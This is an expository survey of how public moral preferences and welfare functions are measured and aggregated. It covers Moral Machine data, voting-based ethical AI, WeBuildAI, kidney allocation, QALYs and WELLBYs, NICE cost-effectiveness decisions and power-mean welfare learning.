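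Awad and colleagues made two main objections in a reply printed with Bigman and Gray's article, one of which concerns wording. The options that favoured a group contained the word "kill", while the third option mentioned only treating lives equally. It could just as accurately have read that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had anticipated this and run a version in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half the questions, but 92.6 per cent still wanted the car to ignore gender and 84.7 per cent wanted it to ignore status.

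The other objection rests on unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After making their 13 decisions, users could set a slider for each attribute to show how much it should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, equal treatment was the most common setting for gender, fitness and social status. It was not the most common setting for age, where the settings mostly favored the young. These data are also flawed, because each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which probably kept many final settings close to those choices.

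On gender, fitness and status, both methods find that people want equal treatment once they can ask for it, which fits the German prohibition. On age, the sliders show a conflict between the public and the commission, while Bigman and Gray's question shows that they mostly agree. A researcher who compares a policy with "public preferences" therefore has to report how those preferences were measured.

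### Letting models vote

A survey of preferences does not yet decide anything. A car or an office needs one answer to a case that perhaps no respondent ever saw, from a public that disagrees. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed to learn a model of each person's preferences and combine the models by methods from the theory of voting. Their procedure has four steps:

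1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes.
2. A program fits a model to each voter's choices. It gives every feature of an outcome a weight, and the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z with probability Φ(β·(x − z)). Here β is the voter's list of weights, x and z are the lists of features, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns a lead of 0 into 50 per cent and a lead of 1 into 84 per cent.
3. The program averages all the voters' weights into one list.
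4. When a dilemma arises, the program scores each available outcome with the averaged weights and picks the highest.

The last step doesn't include a vote because Noothigattu and colleagues proved that it doesn't need one. Although voting rules often disagree about who has won, in a model of this form the outcome with the highest score is always among the winners under any rule that treats voters alike, treats outcomes alike and never penalises an outcome for rising in somebody's ranking. This is because the random part of the model has the same spread for every outcome, so a ranking that puts the higher-scoring of two outcomes first is at least as likely as the same ranking with the two swapped. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends this work by proving that many voting rules meet conditions in this setting that only a few meet in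 ordinary elections.

Averaging the weights also ensures that removing losing outcomes never changes the winner, which some voting rules don't guarantee. Suppose half the voters rank five outcomes x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Under the Borda count, an outcome earns four points for each first place, three for each second and so on, and x wins. If u and v turn out to be impossible, a recount without them makes y the winner, even though no voter has changed their ranking of the other three. A car that used this rule would make glaringly inconsistent choices.

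Noothigattu and colleagues built the system from 18.3 million Moral Machine choices by 1.3 million voters. Each outcome had 23 features, and the average voter had compared only about 14 pairs, too few to determine 23 separate weights. In a simulation with artificial voters and 20 features, the fitted models led to the correct group decision 74.6 per cent of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 88.2 per cent of the time with 100. One remedy is to assume that voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that everyone else's answers help estimate the weights of a voter who gave few. Later researchers tried this on the same data with some success.

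The averaged model picked the same outcome as a vote among the individual models in 98.2 per cent of test dilemmas with two outcomes and 95.1 per cent of those with ten. These figures apply only to the averaging step. Noothigattu and colleagues could not check the individual models in the same way, because nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted on a new dilemma.

### A vote on donated food

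Some of the same researchers applied the idea in WeBuildAI, a project with the Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue. The charity's volunteers carry donated food to organisations such as food pantries. Each donation could go to any of hundreds of recipients, so somebody has to choose, and the most efficient choice is not always the fairest.

The voters were a few dozen people with a stake in the result: donors, recipients, volunteers and the charity's employees. Many of them compared as many as 100 pairs of options, and Noothigattu and colleagues report that the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. Each person's model then voted on their behalf. *WeBuildAI*, a summary by the Institute for the Future of Work, reports that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs and that the process improved procedural fairness. Other researchers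 have since reused the comparisons to estimate a welfare function.

This design avoids several weaknesses of the Moral Machine system. The voters knew the work, answered enough questions for individual models to be meaningful, and would live with the decisions. There were also few enough voters to keep their models separate, whereas a car in an emergency would not have time to run 1.3 million models. But somebody had to decide who counts as a stakeholder and how many votes each group should have. If most of the voters were volunteers, for example, the system might give more weight to short drives than if most were food pantries.

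### What averaging loses

Averaging weights can reverse a majority. Suppose three voters differ only about age. Two have a weight of 1 in favour of the younger group, and the third has a weight of 3 in favour of the older group. The average weight is one third in favour of the older group, so the averaged model spares the old. But averaging the voters' probabilities of choosing each group favours the young by 56 per cent to 44, because the first two voters each choose the young with a probability of 84 per cent and the third almost never does. The third voter's larger weight reflects more consistent choices and, as with the kidney scores, need not mean that the preference matters more. The figure of 98.2 per cent suggests that such reversals were rare in the Moral Machine data, but they can occur only where voters are divided, and those decisions are the most likely to cause a dispute.

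An average can also misrepresent every voter. If half the voters have a weight of 2 in favour of the young and half have a weight of 2 in favour of the old, the average is zero, and the averaged model treats age as irrelevant even though no voter does. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising the electorate as a mixture of a few models instead, one for each camp. This would preserve the disagreement, but their theorem would no longer apply, and somebody would have to choose a voting rule after all. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* uses survey data from Freedman's team at Duke University and a model that economists developed to study car prices, in which tastes vary from buyer to buyer.

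Even a perfect record of the disagreement doesn't settle the moral question of how much say the minority should have. If the system follows the majority, a group with 55 per cent of the votes on an issue will win every decision about it, even over many thousands of decisions. An office could instead side with the minority in 45 per cent of cases, but then it would treat two people in the same position differently for no reason that either could accept.

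### Kidney weights in a simulated exchange

The studies described so far measure preferences but don't show what would happen if somebody acted on them. Freedman and colleagues showed this for a kidney exchange.

One survey on kidney allocation let the public choose the attributes, asking 100 people to list four features of a patient that a policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Age came up 80 times among the features that should count and 10 times among those that should not, followed by health-related behaviour (53 and 5) and general health (44 and 9). Bigman and Gray's respondents mostly rejected age as a ground for saving one person over another, so people may view age differently when allocating kidneys than when deciding whom a self-driving car should save, perhaps because a younger patient can expect more years from a transplant. However, the instructions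 mentioned age as an example, which probably inflated its count.

Freedman and colleagues used the estimated weights only to break ties between solutions with the same number of transplants, because they had not asked anyone whether, for example, two patients of one type should take precedence over three of another.

They simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. About 62 per cent of patients found a match with or without the weights. Every type of patient had about the same chance without the weights, but with them the most favoured patients (30 years old, rare drinkers, no other health problems) found a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured (70, heavy drinkers, cancer in remission). Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match, those in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB, because other pairs usually found a match anyway.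 People who voted for these weights might not realise that they were mainly reordering the patients who already had the worst prospects.

The exact size of the weights mattered very little. The original weights ran from 1 down to 0.003. Freedman and colleagues replaced them with weights in the same order but evenly spaced between 1 and 0.993, and the matches hardly changed. The two sets can still rank options differently. Under the original weights, saving the most and the least favoured patients (1 + 0.003) scores higher than saving the second and third (0.236 + 0.103), while under the evenly spaced weights it scores slightly lower. Such choices must have been rare in the simulation. The small effect of changing the weights somewhat weakens an objection by Noothigattu and colleagues, who think the study's main limitation is that it treats weights derived from choice probabilities as measures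 of social benefit. The objection would apply in full if an exchange used the weights to choose between saving one patient and saving two.

### The same case on different days

Nearly all of these surveys ask each question once. If people would answer differently a week later, part of what a model learns depends on when they were asked. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by giving people the same kidney cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Thirty people took part in the first study and 82 in the second. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that participants would be less likely to recognise them.

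Three of the repeated pairs were easy, and participants in the second study gave their own usual answer to these at least 99 per cent of the time. The other three were controversial. In one, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependant. The second would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependants, but was obese. The patients also differed in how many hours they could work afterwards. Across all the answers, 52.9 per cent favoured the first patient. On average, participants gave their own usual answer 86.4 per cent of the time.

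If everyone had been choosing at random, the second figure would have been only about 60 per cent. Most of the disagreement over this case was therefore between people with fairly settled, opposite views, which is when an average misleads most. Still, the average and spread that Boerstler and colleagues report imply that two answers by the same person to this case would differ about one time in five.

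Accidental clicks do not explain this instability. In the second study, participants were asked to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. Answers were less stable when participants took longer to decide and when they found the decision harder. This suggests that people are least consistent on the trade-offs where policymakers would most want guidance.

Random changes in people's answers have a limited effect on a model of a whole population, because they partly cancel out over many respondents. They are a more serious problem for a system like WeBuildAI, in which each model represents one person. Boerstler and colleagues did not test whether their participants' collective judgement shifted, but when they fitted models to different sessions by the same participants, the models' predictions differed significantly. Some participants may have changed how they made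 the decision, not just their answers to a few close cases.

A model can also predict answers well while misrepresenting the reasoning behind them. Freedman and colleagues scored each of the eight patients directly and also fitted a simpler model, in which each attribute multiplies a patient's score by a fixed factor. The factors appear to be about 0.09 for being 70, 0.13 for heavy drinking and 0.29 for past cancer, although the published table seems to list some of the resulting scores under the wrong patients. The simpler model fits the pooled answers well. For example, it gives a young heavy drinker with past cancer a score of 0.13 × 0.29, or 0.038, compared with a directly estimated score of 0.036.

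Pooled answers can show a graded trade-off between the three attributes even when no respondent traded anything off. This would happen if a third of the respondents looked only at age, a third only at drinking and a third only at cancer. Finding out whether individuals weigh all three attributes or look at only one requires modeling each person separately, as *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* does. The difference matters in new cases, because someone who weighs all three might give the kidney to an older patient if the younger one drank heavily enough, while someone who looks only at age never would.

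## Building welfare measures from health and life-satisfaction data

To use a welfare function, an analyst has to measure how much each person gains. Government analysts often measure this in years of healthy life or in points on a life-satisfaction scale. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) relies on years of healthy life when deciding which new medicines the health service in England should pay for. It has published hundreds of these decisions, so researchers have been able to check how well the measure predicts them.

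### Quality-adjusted life years

A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life in full health, or a longer period in worse health that people consider equally good. Each state of health is given a value, with full health at 1, being dead at 0, and states that people consider worse than death below 0. An analyst multiplies the years a patient spends in each state by that state's value and adds up the results.

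The EQ-5D questionnaire is a common way to describe a health state. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the original version, patients rate each at one of three levels of severity, giving 243 possible states.

The values come from surveys of the public. In a time trade-off survey, an interviewer asks a respondent to compare living for ten years in some state and then dying with living a shorter life in full health. The interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until the respondent finds the two equally good. If ten years with severe pain are as good as seven in full health, that state has a value of 0.7. Respondents value only a sample of the states, so researchers use a regression to estimate how much each level of each problem lowers the value, and calculate the values of the other states from these deductions. The deductions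 are impact weights because they set how much pain counts relative to, for example, difficulty walking. The full list of values is called a value set.

Suppose a patient would live for four years in a state valued at 0.5 on her current treatment, and for five years in a state valued at 0.7 on a new drug. Ignoring any discount for later years, she gains

5 × 0.7 − 4 × 0.5 = 1.5 QALYs.

If the drug costs £45,000 more than her current treatment, it costs £30,000 per QALY gained. An agency with a threshold of λ pounds per QALY approves the drug if this figure is below λ. In principle, λ reflects the health that other patients would lose if the money were spent on the drug instead of their care.

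The result depends heavily on the value set. If respondents to a new survey valued the patient's original state at 0.6 instead of 0.5, she would gain only 1.1 QALYs and the cost per QALY would rise to about £41,000, although the drug would help her just as much. This matters in practice because NICE (2025) has committed to adopting a new value set.

### Life-satisfaction regressions

Britain's Office for National Statistics asks about 300,000 people a year how satisfied they are with their lives, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). Nobody asks them what makes them satisfied. Researchers infer this by fitting an equation such as

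life satisfaction = a + b_Y × ln(income) + b_U × (unemployed) + other factors.

Each coefficient estimates how much life satisfaction changes with one factor when the others stay the same. The model uses the logarithm of income, so a 10 per cent rise in income has the same effect on rich and poor.

The ratio of two coefficients gives a trade-off. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* (2021) lists estimates that unemployment lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points, apart from the effect of lost wages, and that going from "occasionally" to "hardly ever" lonely raises it by 0.7 points. If both are right, a year of this reduction in loneliness is worth about one and a half times as much as a year of employment, wages aside.

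Comparing a coefficient with the coefficient on income gives its monetary value. A person who loses 0.46 points needs their income multiplied by exp(0.46 / b_Y) to be as satisfied as before. Estimates of b_Y vary greatly. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021), the background paper to the guidance, collects several. The last column below applies them to unemployment.

| Source of the estimate | b_Y | Income needed to offset unemployment |
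|---|---|---|
| British people followed from age 34 to 42 | 0.13 | 34 times the original |
| Swedish lottery winners, long run | 0.35 to 0.50 | 2.5 to 3.7 times |
| British lottery winners, short run | 1.7 | 1.3 times |
| British survey of willingness to pay | 1.96 | 1.3 times |

The first estimate isn't credible, partly because people who differ in income also differ in other ways, and happier people go on to earn more, so the regression doesn't isolate the effect of money. People may also barely notice small changes in their income. Lottery wins are closer to an experiment, but winners only gain money, and people tend to react more strongly to losing it.

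### The Treasury's value for one point

In its 2021 guidance, HM Treasury recommends valuing one point of life satisfaction for one year, which it calls a WELLBY (wellbeing-adjusted life year), at £13,000, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000, in 2019 prices. At £13,000 per WELLBY, a programme that raises each participant's life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years is worth £2,600 per person per year. A Scottish Government evaluation used the method to value moving people from unemployment into work. For later years, analysts raise the figure in line with inflation and growth in income per head.

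The lower end of the range comes from the QALY. The government valued a QALY at £60,000 in 2014, or £70,158 in 2019 prices. People with no health problems report a life satisfaction of about 8, and the Treasury assumes that a life at 1 is about as good as being dead. A QALY is then equivalent to seven points of life satisfaction, so each point is worth £70,158 / 7, or about £10,000. There is little evidence about where the bottom of this scale should be. One small British study estimated that people are indifferent between living and dying at about 2, which would raise the value of a point to £11,700.

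The upper end of the range comes from the willingness-to-pay survey in the last row of the table. For small changes, the value of a point is income divided by b_Y. Dividing average earnings of £30,673 by 1.96 gives £15,649, which the Treasury rounds to £16,000. The recommended value of £13,000 is the midpoint of the range.

These two ends are less independent than they look, because one of the Treasury's criteria for choosing a method was consistency with the values that the government already used. The discussion paper argues against a b_Y of 0.35 because it would make a single point worth about £80,000 a year, more than a year of life in full health. Checking for consistency is a sensible way to catch an implausible estimate, but it also means that the approximate agreement between the £13,000 and the value of a QALY can't count as evidence for either.

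Comparing the life-satisfaction method with a different one gives some idea of the uncertainty. A study for Anglian Water estimated from survey answers and flood records that sewage flooding inside a home lowered life satisfaction by 0.508 points for six months. After further steps, HM Treasury's method values this harm at £145,220 per property. Asking customers directly about paying to reduce the risk gave a value of £101,500. The life-satisfaction value was also higher for the two other kinds of flooding. The Treasury suggests that the gap may arise because the life-satisfaction method uses floods that happened, while the direct questions concern a hypothetical risk.

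### What the measures assume

QALYs and life-satisfaction scores both treat a unit as the same amount of welfare for everyone. Using life satisfaction also requires that a move from 3 to 4 add as much welfare as a move from 7 to 8. If some people rarely use the bottom half of the scale, however badly things go, their scores will understate their losses. QALYs avoid part of this problem because patients report specific difficulties, such as trouble washing or dressing, and everyone with the same difficulties gets the same value. But that value is an average of the public's judgments, so it may understate how much a concert pianist loses from stiff hands.

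The coefficients must also measure causal effects. Estimates of patients' gains from a new drug usually start from a randomised trial, while most life-satisfaction estimates come from surveys. The Treasury is fairly confident in the estimate for unemployment because studies of factory closures and recessions support it, but it describes the causal effect of loneliness as unclear. If a third factor, such as a difficult temperament, makes people both lonelier and less satisfied, the ratio of one and a half to one calculated above is too high.

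Finally, adding up the units gives everyone a welfare weight of 1. The Treasury uses the same £13,000 for rich and poor on grounds of equity, although rich people would generally pay more for a given gain. Adding up also gives no extra weight to losses concentrated on one person. One person losing 0.7 points for a year counts as a £9,100 loss, the same as seven people losing 0.1 points each. The formula using the logarithm of income, which the Treasury keeps as an optional check on large effects, gives about £13,200 for the single loss and about £11,200 in total for the seven smaller ones.

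Neither measure covers everything that matters. QALYs leave out loneliness unless it affects health, and life-satisfaction scores are too coarse to detect the benefit of a slightly safer road. The Treasury tells analysts to use QALYs where they have direct evidence on health, and not to add life-satisfaction values as well, since this would count the same benefit twice.

### Predicting NICE's decisions

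Until 2026, NICE normally recommended treatments that cost less than £20,000 per QALY. Between £20,000 and £30,000, its committees also considered factors such as how uncertain the estimate was and how innovative the treatment was. Above £30,000, they wanted an increasingly strong case. These are stated priorities, so researchers fitted choice models to the committees' decisions to find out what they did in practice.

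Devlin and Parkin (2003) made the first attempt in *Does NICE have a cost effectiveness threshold*, published in a journal in 2004. They split NICE's guidance up to May 2002 into 51 decisions for or against using a treatment in a particular group of patients. They had enough data on 33 of these to fit a model that predicts the probability of rejection. The model classified 28 of the 33 correctly (85 per cent) using only the cost per QALY, or the cost per year of life where NICE gave no QALYs.

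This is less impressive than it sounds because NICE had accepted 26 of the 33, so a model that always predicted acceptance would have scored 79 per cent. The cost-only model identified just two of the seven rejections, and the effect of cost was not statistically significant. Some decisions looked odd on cost alone, such as rejecting a cytology test at £1,100 per QALY and accepting Orlistat, an obesity drug, at £46,000. When Devlin and Parkin added the uncertainty of the estimate and the number of people with the disease, the model classified 30 decisions correctly. These additions helped to explain the odd cases, since the estimate for the cytology test was very uncertain and obesity affects many people.

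Rejection became as likely as acceptance at a cost of £57,000 in the simplest model, and at between £35,000 and £40,000 in the fullest model, which also took into account whether patients had any other treatment. These figures are imprecise because the data included only seven rejections.

Dakin, Devlin and colleagues (2014) repeated the exercise with far more data in *The influence of cost-effectiveness and other factors on NICE decisions*, a study funded by a group of pharmaceutical companies. They divided 229 appraisals published by the end of 2011 into 763 decisions. About 430 of these had a usable cost per QALY for a treatment that was both more effective and more expensive than the alternative.

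NICE had considered more than one estimate of the cost per QALY in 45 per cent of the decisions with usable figures, and the researchers couldn't tell which one the committee had relied on. They therefore drew one at random for each decision, fitted the model, repeated this 100 times and combined the results.

Cost per QALY alone predicted 82 per cent of decisions correctly, and a treatment was as likely to be rejected as recommended at £43,949. The published results imply a curve of roughly

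P(recommended) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.067 × (c − 43.9)))

where c is the cost per QALY in thousands of pounds. At £30,000, the top of NICE's stated range, a treatment still had about a 72 per cent chance. With the other factors included, the best model predicted 87 per cent of decisions, and its even-odds point was £39,417.

The 82 per cent is better evidence than the earlier 85, because always predicting "yes" would have scored only 67 per cent. The model identified 93 per cent of the recommendations and 59 per cent of the rejections. Without the cost per QALY, all the other factors together predicted 73 per cent of decisions correctly. Dakin and colleagues had too few appraisals to hold any out for testing, so they calculated these percentages on the same decisions they used to fit the model, and the results may be too high. But they suspect that about two-thirds of the errors arose because they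 couldn't identify the figure the committee had relied on.

The result also applies only to decisions that cost per QALY could have influenced. In 161 of the 763 decisions (21 per cent), the committee decided on clinical grounds or because evidence was lacking, without considering cost-effectiveness.

### What the measure left out

NICE seems to have approved treatments at a higher cost per QALY than it said it would. Its committees may have valued every QALY at about £40,000, or they may have kept to £30,000 in ordinary cases and made exceptions for treatments with some other merit, which raised the average. Dakin and colleagues accept that unmeasured factors would push up their estimate in this way.

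Devlin and Parkin describe one such case, in which NICE accepted riluzole, a drug for motor neurone disease, at an estimated cost of £38,750 per QALY. NICE's guidance mentioned the severity of the disease, patients' short life expectancy, and the value patients place on surviving longer without a breathing tube.

Yet across all the decisions, Dakin and colleagues found no clear effect of severity, of patients being children, or of patients having no other treatment. Besides cost, only the type of disease had a statistically significant effect. In the best model, the even-odds point was £46,082 for cancer and £20,356 for respiratory disease. This might reflect a preference for cancer patients, or something else that cancer appraisals had in common. The finding on severity is weak because NICE doesn't record how severe it considers a condition, so the researchers used an average for each broad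 category of disease. A mild case and a fatal one in the same category therefore got the same score.

### Writing the exceptions into the rules

NICE later turned some of these exceptions into explicit rules. In January 2009 it introduced an end-of-life rule, which let committees apply a welfare weight above 1 to QALYs from treatments that extend the lives of people who are close to death. If the weight were 1.5, a drug that cost £45,000 per QALY would count as costing £30,000.

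Dakin and colleagues estimated that treatments meeting the end-of-life criteria had 3.4 times the odds of a recommendation, but the plausible range ran from 0.64 to 17.9, so the rule may have had no effect. NICE recommended treatments in 75 per cent of cancer decisions before January 2009 and 46 per cent afterwards. The researchers think NICE may already have been making informal allowances for end-of-life treatments before then. The later treatments may also have been more expensive or less effective, so the fall doesn't show that the rule failed.

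In 2022 NICE replaced the end-of-life rule with a severity modifier. The modifier gives extra weight to QALYs for people who would otherwise lose a large part of their future health, whether or not they are about to die. A young adult with a disabling lifelong condition can qualify under the new rule but not the old one.

Other departures from equal weight depend on the type of disease or treatment. NICE says it can pay £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for treatments of ultra-rare diseases, because companies find it hard to develop medicines and gather evidence for so few patients. It can also accept a higher price where there are large health inequalities, as it did with a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease. For some cures, such as one for a childhood cancer, it values future costs and benefits differently, which raises the price it will accept by about 10 per cent. A researcher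 repeating the Dakin study on recent decisions would first have to build these rules into the measure. Otherwise their effects would appear in the model as errors, or as a higher threshold for everyone.

The standard threshold rose in April 2026 from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY, a change NICE had announced on 1 December 2025. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* describes it as the first formal increase since NICE began in 1999. Prices rose throughout that period, so the old range had been falling in real terms.

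Ministers made the decision, and NICE needed a direction from the health secretary to apply it. The stated aim was to support the life sciences sector and the wider economy, a benefit QALYs don't measure. NICE already recommended 91 per cent of the medicines it evaluated, about 70 a year, and expects to recommend three to five more each year as a result.

A higher threshold favours patients who will receive new medicines over patients elsewhere in the health service, whose care competes for the same budget, though it doesn't change how NICE ranks those medicines against each other. Dakin and colleagues noted that the treatments NICE approved often cost far more per QALY than one study estimated the service paid elsewhere. Their cost per QALY was closer to what members of the public said in surveys they would pay. If that estimate is right, the health service loses more QALYs than it gains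 when it pays for medicines near the new threshold.

### What the public would prioritise

Dakin and colleagues report that NICE's officials have defended their exceptions by arguing that society gives priority to serious conditions, places special value on extending life near its end, and would give treatments for children the benefit of the doubt.

The surveys of kidney allocation support the idea that people care about more than the size of the health gain. In the controversial case from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, a slight majority of answers favoured the patient who would gain 10 years of life over the one who would gain 20. If both would live in similar health, a rule that maximised QALYs would always choose the other patient. NICE's severity modifier wouldn't explain the majority's choice either, since it doesn't account for waiting time, dependants or obesity.

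The comparison is harder to interpret for age. QALYs already favour the young when a treatment saves lives, because younger patients usually have more years to gain. Respondents who favoured younger patients in the survey by Freedman and colleagues may have wanted only what a QALY calculation would recommend, or they may also have wanted to give extra weight to each year of a young person's life. Their answers can't distinguish the two because they weren't told how many years each patient would gain.

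Respondents also preferred patients with no history of cancer, possibly because they expected a patient with past cancer to benefit less from the kidney. This preference is therefore not clear evidence against a severity weight. To test whether the public shares NICE's concern for the severely ill, a survey would have to describe two patients who would gain the same number of QALYs and vary only how ill they would be without treatment.

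## Learning a welfare function from comparisons between policies

Adding up QALYs or points of life satisfaction fixes the welfare function in advance, because a unit counts the same whoever receives it. A researcher can instead estimate the function from a decision-maker's choices. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of American public health officials who closed schools during the Covid-19 pandemic to protect medically vulnerable people, even though this left pupils and parents worse off. If the officials were trying to maximise a welfare function, their decisions are evidence of which one. The paper also works out how the number of choices needed to learn the function grows with the number of people affected.

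In this set-up, each policy is a list of utilities, one for each person, measuring how well that person fares under it. The researcher knows these lists. In one version of the problem, the decision-maker gives each policy a welfare score, while in the second she only picks the better of two policies. The second version is closer to real records, since officials choose between policies far more often than they score them.

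### The power mean

Pardeshi and colleagues assume that the decision-maker's welfare function is a weighted power mean:

M = (w₁u₁^p + w₂u₂^p + … + w_d u_d^p)^(1/p)

Here d is the number of people, u₁ is the first person's utility, which must be positive, and w₁ is that person's weight. The weights add up to 1. The power p controls how much inequality counts against a policy. A policy with a score of M is as good, by this function, as one that gives everybody a utility of M.

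The table shows the scores of three policies for two people with equal weights.

| p | Welfare function | (9, 1) | (16, 1) | (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Utilitarian (the average) | 5 | 8.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | | 4 | 6.25 | 4 |
| 0 | Nash (based on the product) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| −1 | | 1.8 | 1.9 | 4 |
| towards −∞ | Worst-off person | 1 | 1 | 4 |

At p = 1 the exponents disappear and the formula is a weighted average. At p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, but as p approaches 0 the score approaches the product u₁^w₁ × u₂^w₂ × …, which economists call Nash welfare. When p is very negative, the score depends almost entirely on the lowest utility. At p = −10, for example, a utility of 1 contributes 1 to the sum before weighting, while a utility of 9 contributes less than a billionth.

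The power p also determines how much a small gain to one person counts relative to the same gain to another. With equal weights, a small gain to someone at 1 counts as much as the same gain to someone at 9 if p = 1, three times as much if p = 0.5, and nine times as much if p = 0.

### Why this family

Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, derives the family from a list of axioms. The first five are standard in welfare economics:

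- Monotonicity: a policy gets better if somebody gains and nobody loses.
- Symmetry: swapping two people, along with their weights, makes no difference.
- Continuity: a tiny change in utilities can't make the ranking jump.
- Independence of unconcerned agents: if some people fare equally well under both policies, how well they fare doesn't affect which policy is better.
- Independence of common scale: multiplying everybody's utility by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged.

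By the Debreu–Gorman theorem, any welfare function that satisfies all five axioms ranks policies by a sum of powers or logarithms of the utilities. Cousins adds two axioms, which require welfare to have the same units as utility and to equal 1 when everybody's utility is 1. Only the power mean satisfies all seven. The last two don't affect which policy ranks higher, so a researcher whose only data are choices between policies needs only the first five.

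A further axiom, the Pigou–Dalton principle, requires that welfare not fall when utilities become more equal while their average stays the same, which restricts p to 1 or below. Cousins describes the power mean as "effectively the only reasonable family", but someone who rejects the fourth or fifth axiom need not agree.

### What two choices reveal

Suppose an official gives two people equal weight and chooses (4, 4) over (9, 1). The score of (4, 4) is 4 whatever the value of p. The score of (9, 1) rises with p, and the two are equal at p = 0.5:

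(½ × √9 + ½ × √1)² = 2² = 4

Her choice means that p is below 0.5. She then chooses (16, 1) over (4, 4). These two policies score the same at p = 0, because √(16 × 1) = 4, so p must be above 0. Her two choices place p between 0 and 0.5, which rules out the utilitarian, Nash and worst-off functions. A third choice, between (11.2, 1) and (4, 4), would halve this interval, because its indifference point is at about 0.25. A choice between (9, 5) and (4, 4) would reveal nothing about p, because (9, 5) is better for both people and so every power mean ranks it higher.

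This conclusion assumes equal weights. A utilitarian who gives the first person a weight of 0.3 and the second 0.7 would make the same two choices, because her average is 3.4 for (9, 1), 4 for (4, 4) and 5.5 for (16, 1). A researcher who doesn't know the weights could also ask for a choice between (1, 9) and (4, 4). This utilitarian would choose (1, 9), with an average of 6.6, while someone with equal weights and a p between 0 and 0.5 would still choose (4, 4).

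### How many comparisons it takes

In the two-person example, the answer to each question changes only once as p rises. With more people, it can change back. Take three people with equal weights and a choice between (2, 2, 9) and (1, 8, 8). The first policy wins if p is below about −0.6, because its worst-off person does better. The second wins if p is between about −0.6 and 5.9. Above that, the first wins again, because the highest utility then matters most.

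Pardeshi and colleagues proved that, when the weights are known, the answer to a comparison affecting d people can change at most 2d − 1 times as p varies. Power means can therefore produce at most (2d − 1)m + 1 of the 2^m conceivable patterns of answers to m comparisons. This means they can't match every pattern of answers to 12 or more comparisons affecting 100 people, or to 26 or more affecting a million. If a power mean fits many more comparisons than this, the fit is unlikely to be luck, and the power mean should predict new choices nearly as well. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy therefore grows only with log d.

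If the weights are unknown, the researcher has another d − 1 numbers to estimate, and the amount of data needed grows with d log d. Going from 100 people to 200 raises the amount needed by about 15 per cent with known weights, but more than doubles it with unknown weights. When the decision-maker scores policies and the weights are known, the number of people doesn't matter, because the power mean only rises with p, so a score normally corresponds to a single value of p.

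Mistakes in the answers raise the requirement. Pardeshi and colleagues consider two kinds:

- Random noise: each answer is wrong with the same probability ρ. The number of comparisons needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is about 1.6 if a tenth of the answers are wrong and 25 if four-tenths are. At one half, the answers contain no information.
- Logistic noise: as in the basic choice model, mistakes are more common when the policies are close in welfare. The decision-maker chooses policy u over policy v with probability M(u)^τ / (M(u)^τ + M(v)^τ), where a higher τ means more consistent choices. If the policies score 5 and 4, she picks the better one 56 per cent of the time at τ = 1 and 90 per cent at τ = 10.

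With logistic noise, the number of comparisons needed again grows with d log d if the weights are unknown, but it doesn't grow with d if they are known. This result concerns how well the model predicts probabilities, not how often it picks the right policy. The probability depends on two scores that each rise steadily with p, so additional people don't make the function harder to learn when the weights are known. A wider range of utilities or allowing for a higher τ does make it harder.

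All these results describe rates of growth, and the guarantees behind them are very conservative. For 100 people with known weights and no noise, the published formula would require roughly 27 million comparisons to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, an error rate within five percentage points of the best achievable. In simulations with logistic noise, only 71.4 per cent of the training answers were correct on average, but functions learned with known weights still averaged over 93 per cent accuracy on noise-free choices, whatever the number of people. With unknown weights, accuracy fell as the number of people grew.

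### Searching for p and the weights

If p is fixed and positive, policy u beats policy v whenever

w₁(u₁^p − v₁^p) + w₂(u₂^p − v₂^p) + … > 0

This is a simple weighted sum, so a computer can search for the weights fairly easily. Searching for p is harder because answers can change back and forth as p rises, and a program that improves p in small steps may stop at a value that only looks best among its neighbours. Pardeshi and colleagues therefore try many values of p in turn:

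1. The program takes each p from −3.5 to 3.5 in steps of 0.1, which makes 71 values.
2. For each p, it finds weights by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly changes them a little in the direction that most reduces the error. It starts from several different sets of weights in case one leads to a poor result. When the data are comparisons, it estimates τ as well.
3. It keeps the combination of p and weights with the smallest error.

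With 18 people, the search took about half an hour on one graphics processor. Pardeshi and colleagues have no proof that the second step always finds the best weights, and they warn that the computation could be impractical for a population of 100 million.

### The food-donation experiment

They tested the program on data from the WeBuildAI project. The utilities came from the learned models of 18 stakeholders. Each model scores possible recipients on eight features, such as travel time and the local poverty rate.

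The experiment used simulated welfare scores and choices, not those of real decision-makers. The researchers picked a value of p and a random set of weights, used these to generate the scores or choices, added noise, and checked whether the program could recover the original function. In the task with welfare scores, they set p = 2.72. The estimates of p and the weights moved closer to the original values as the noise fell and the number of samples grew.

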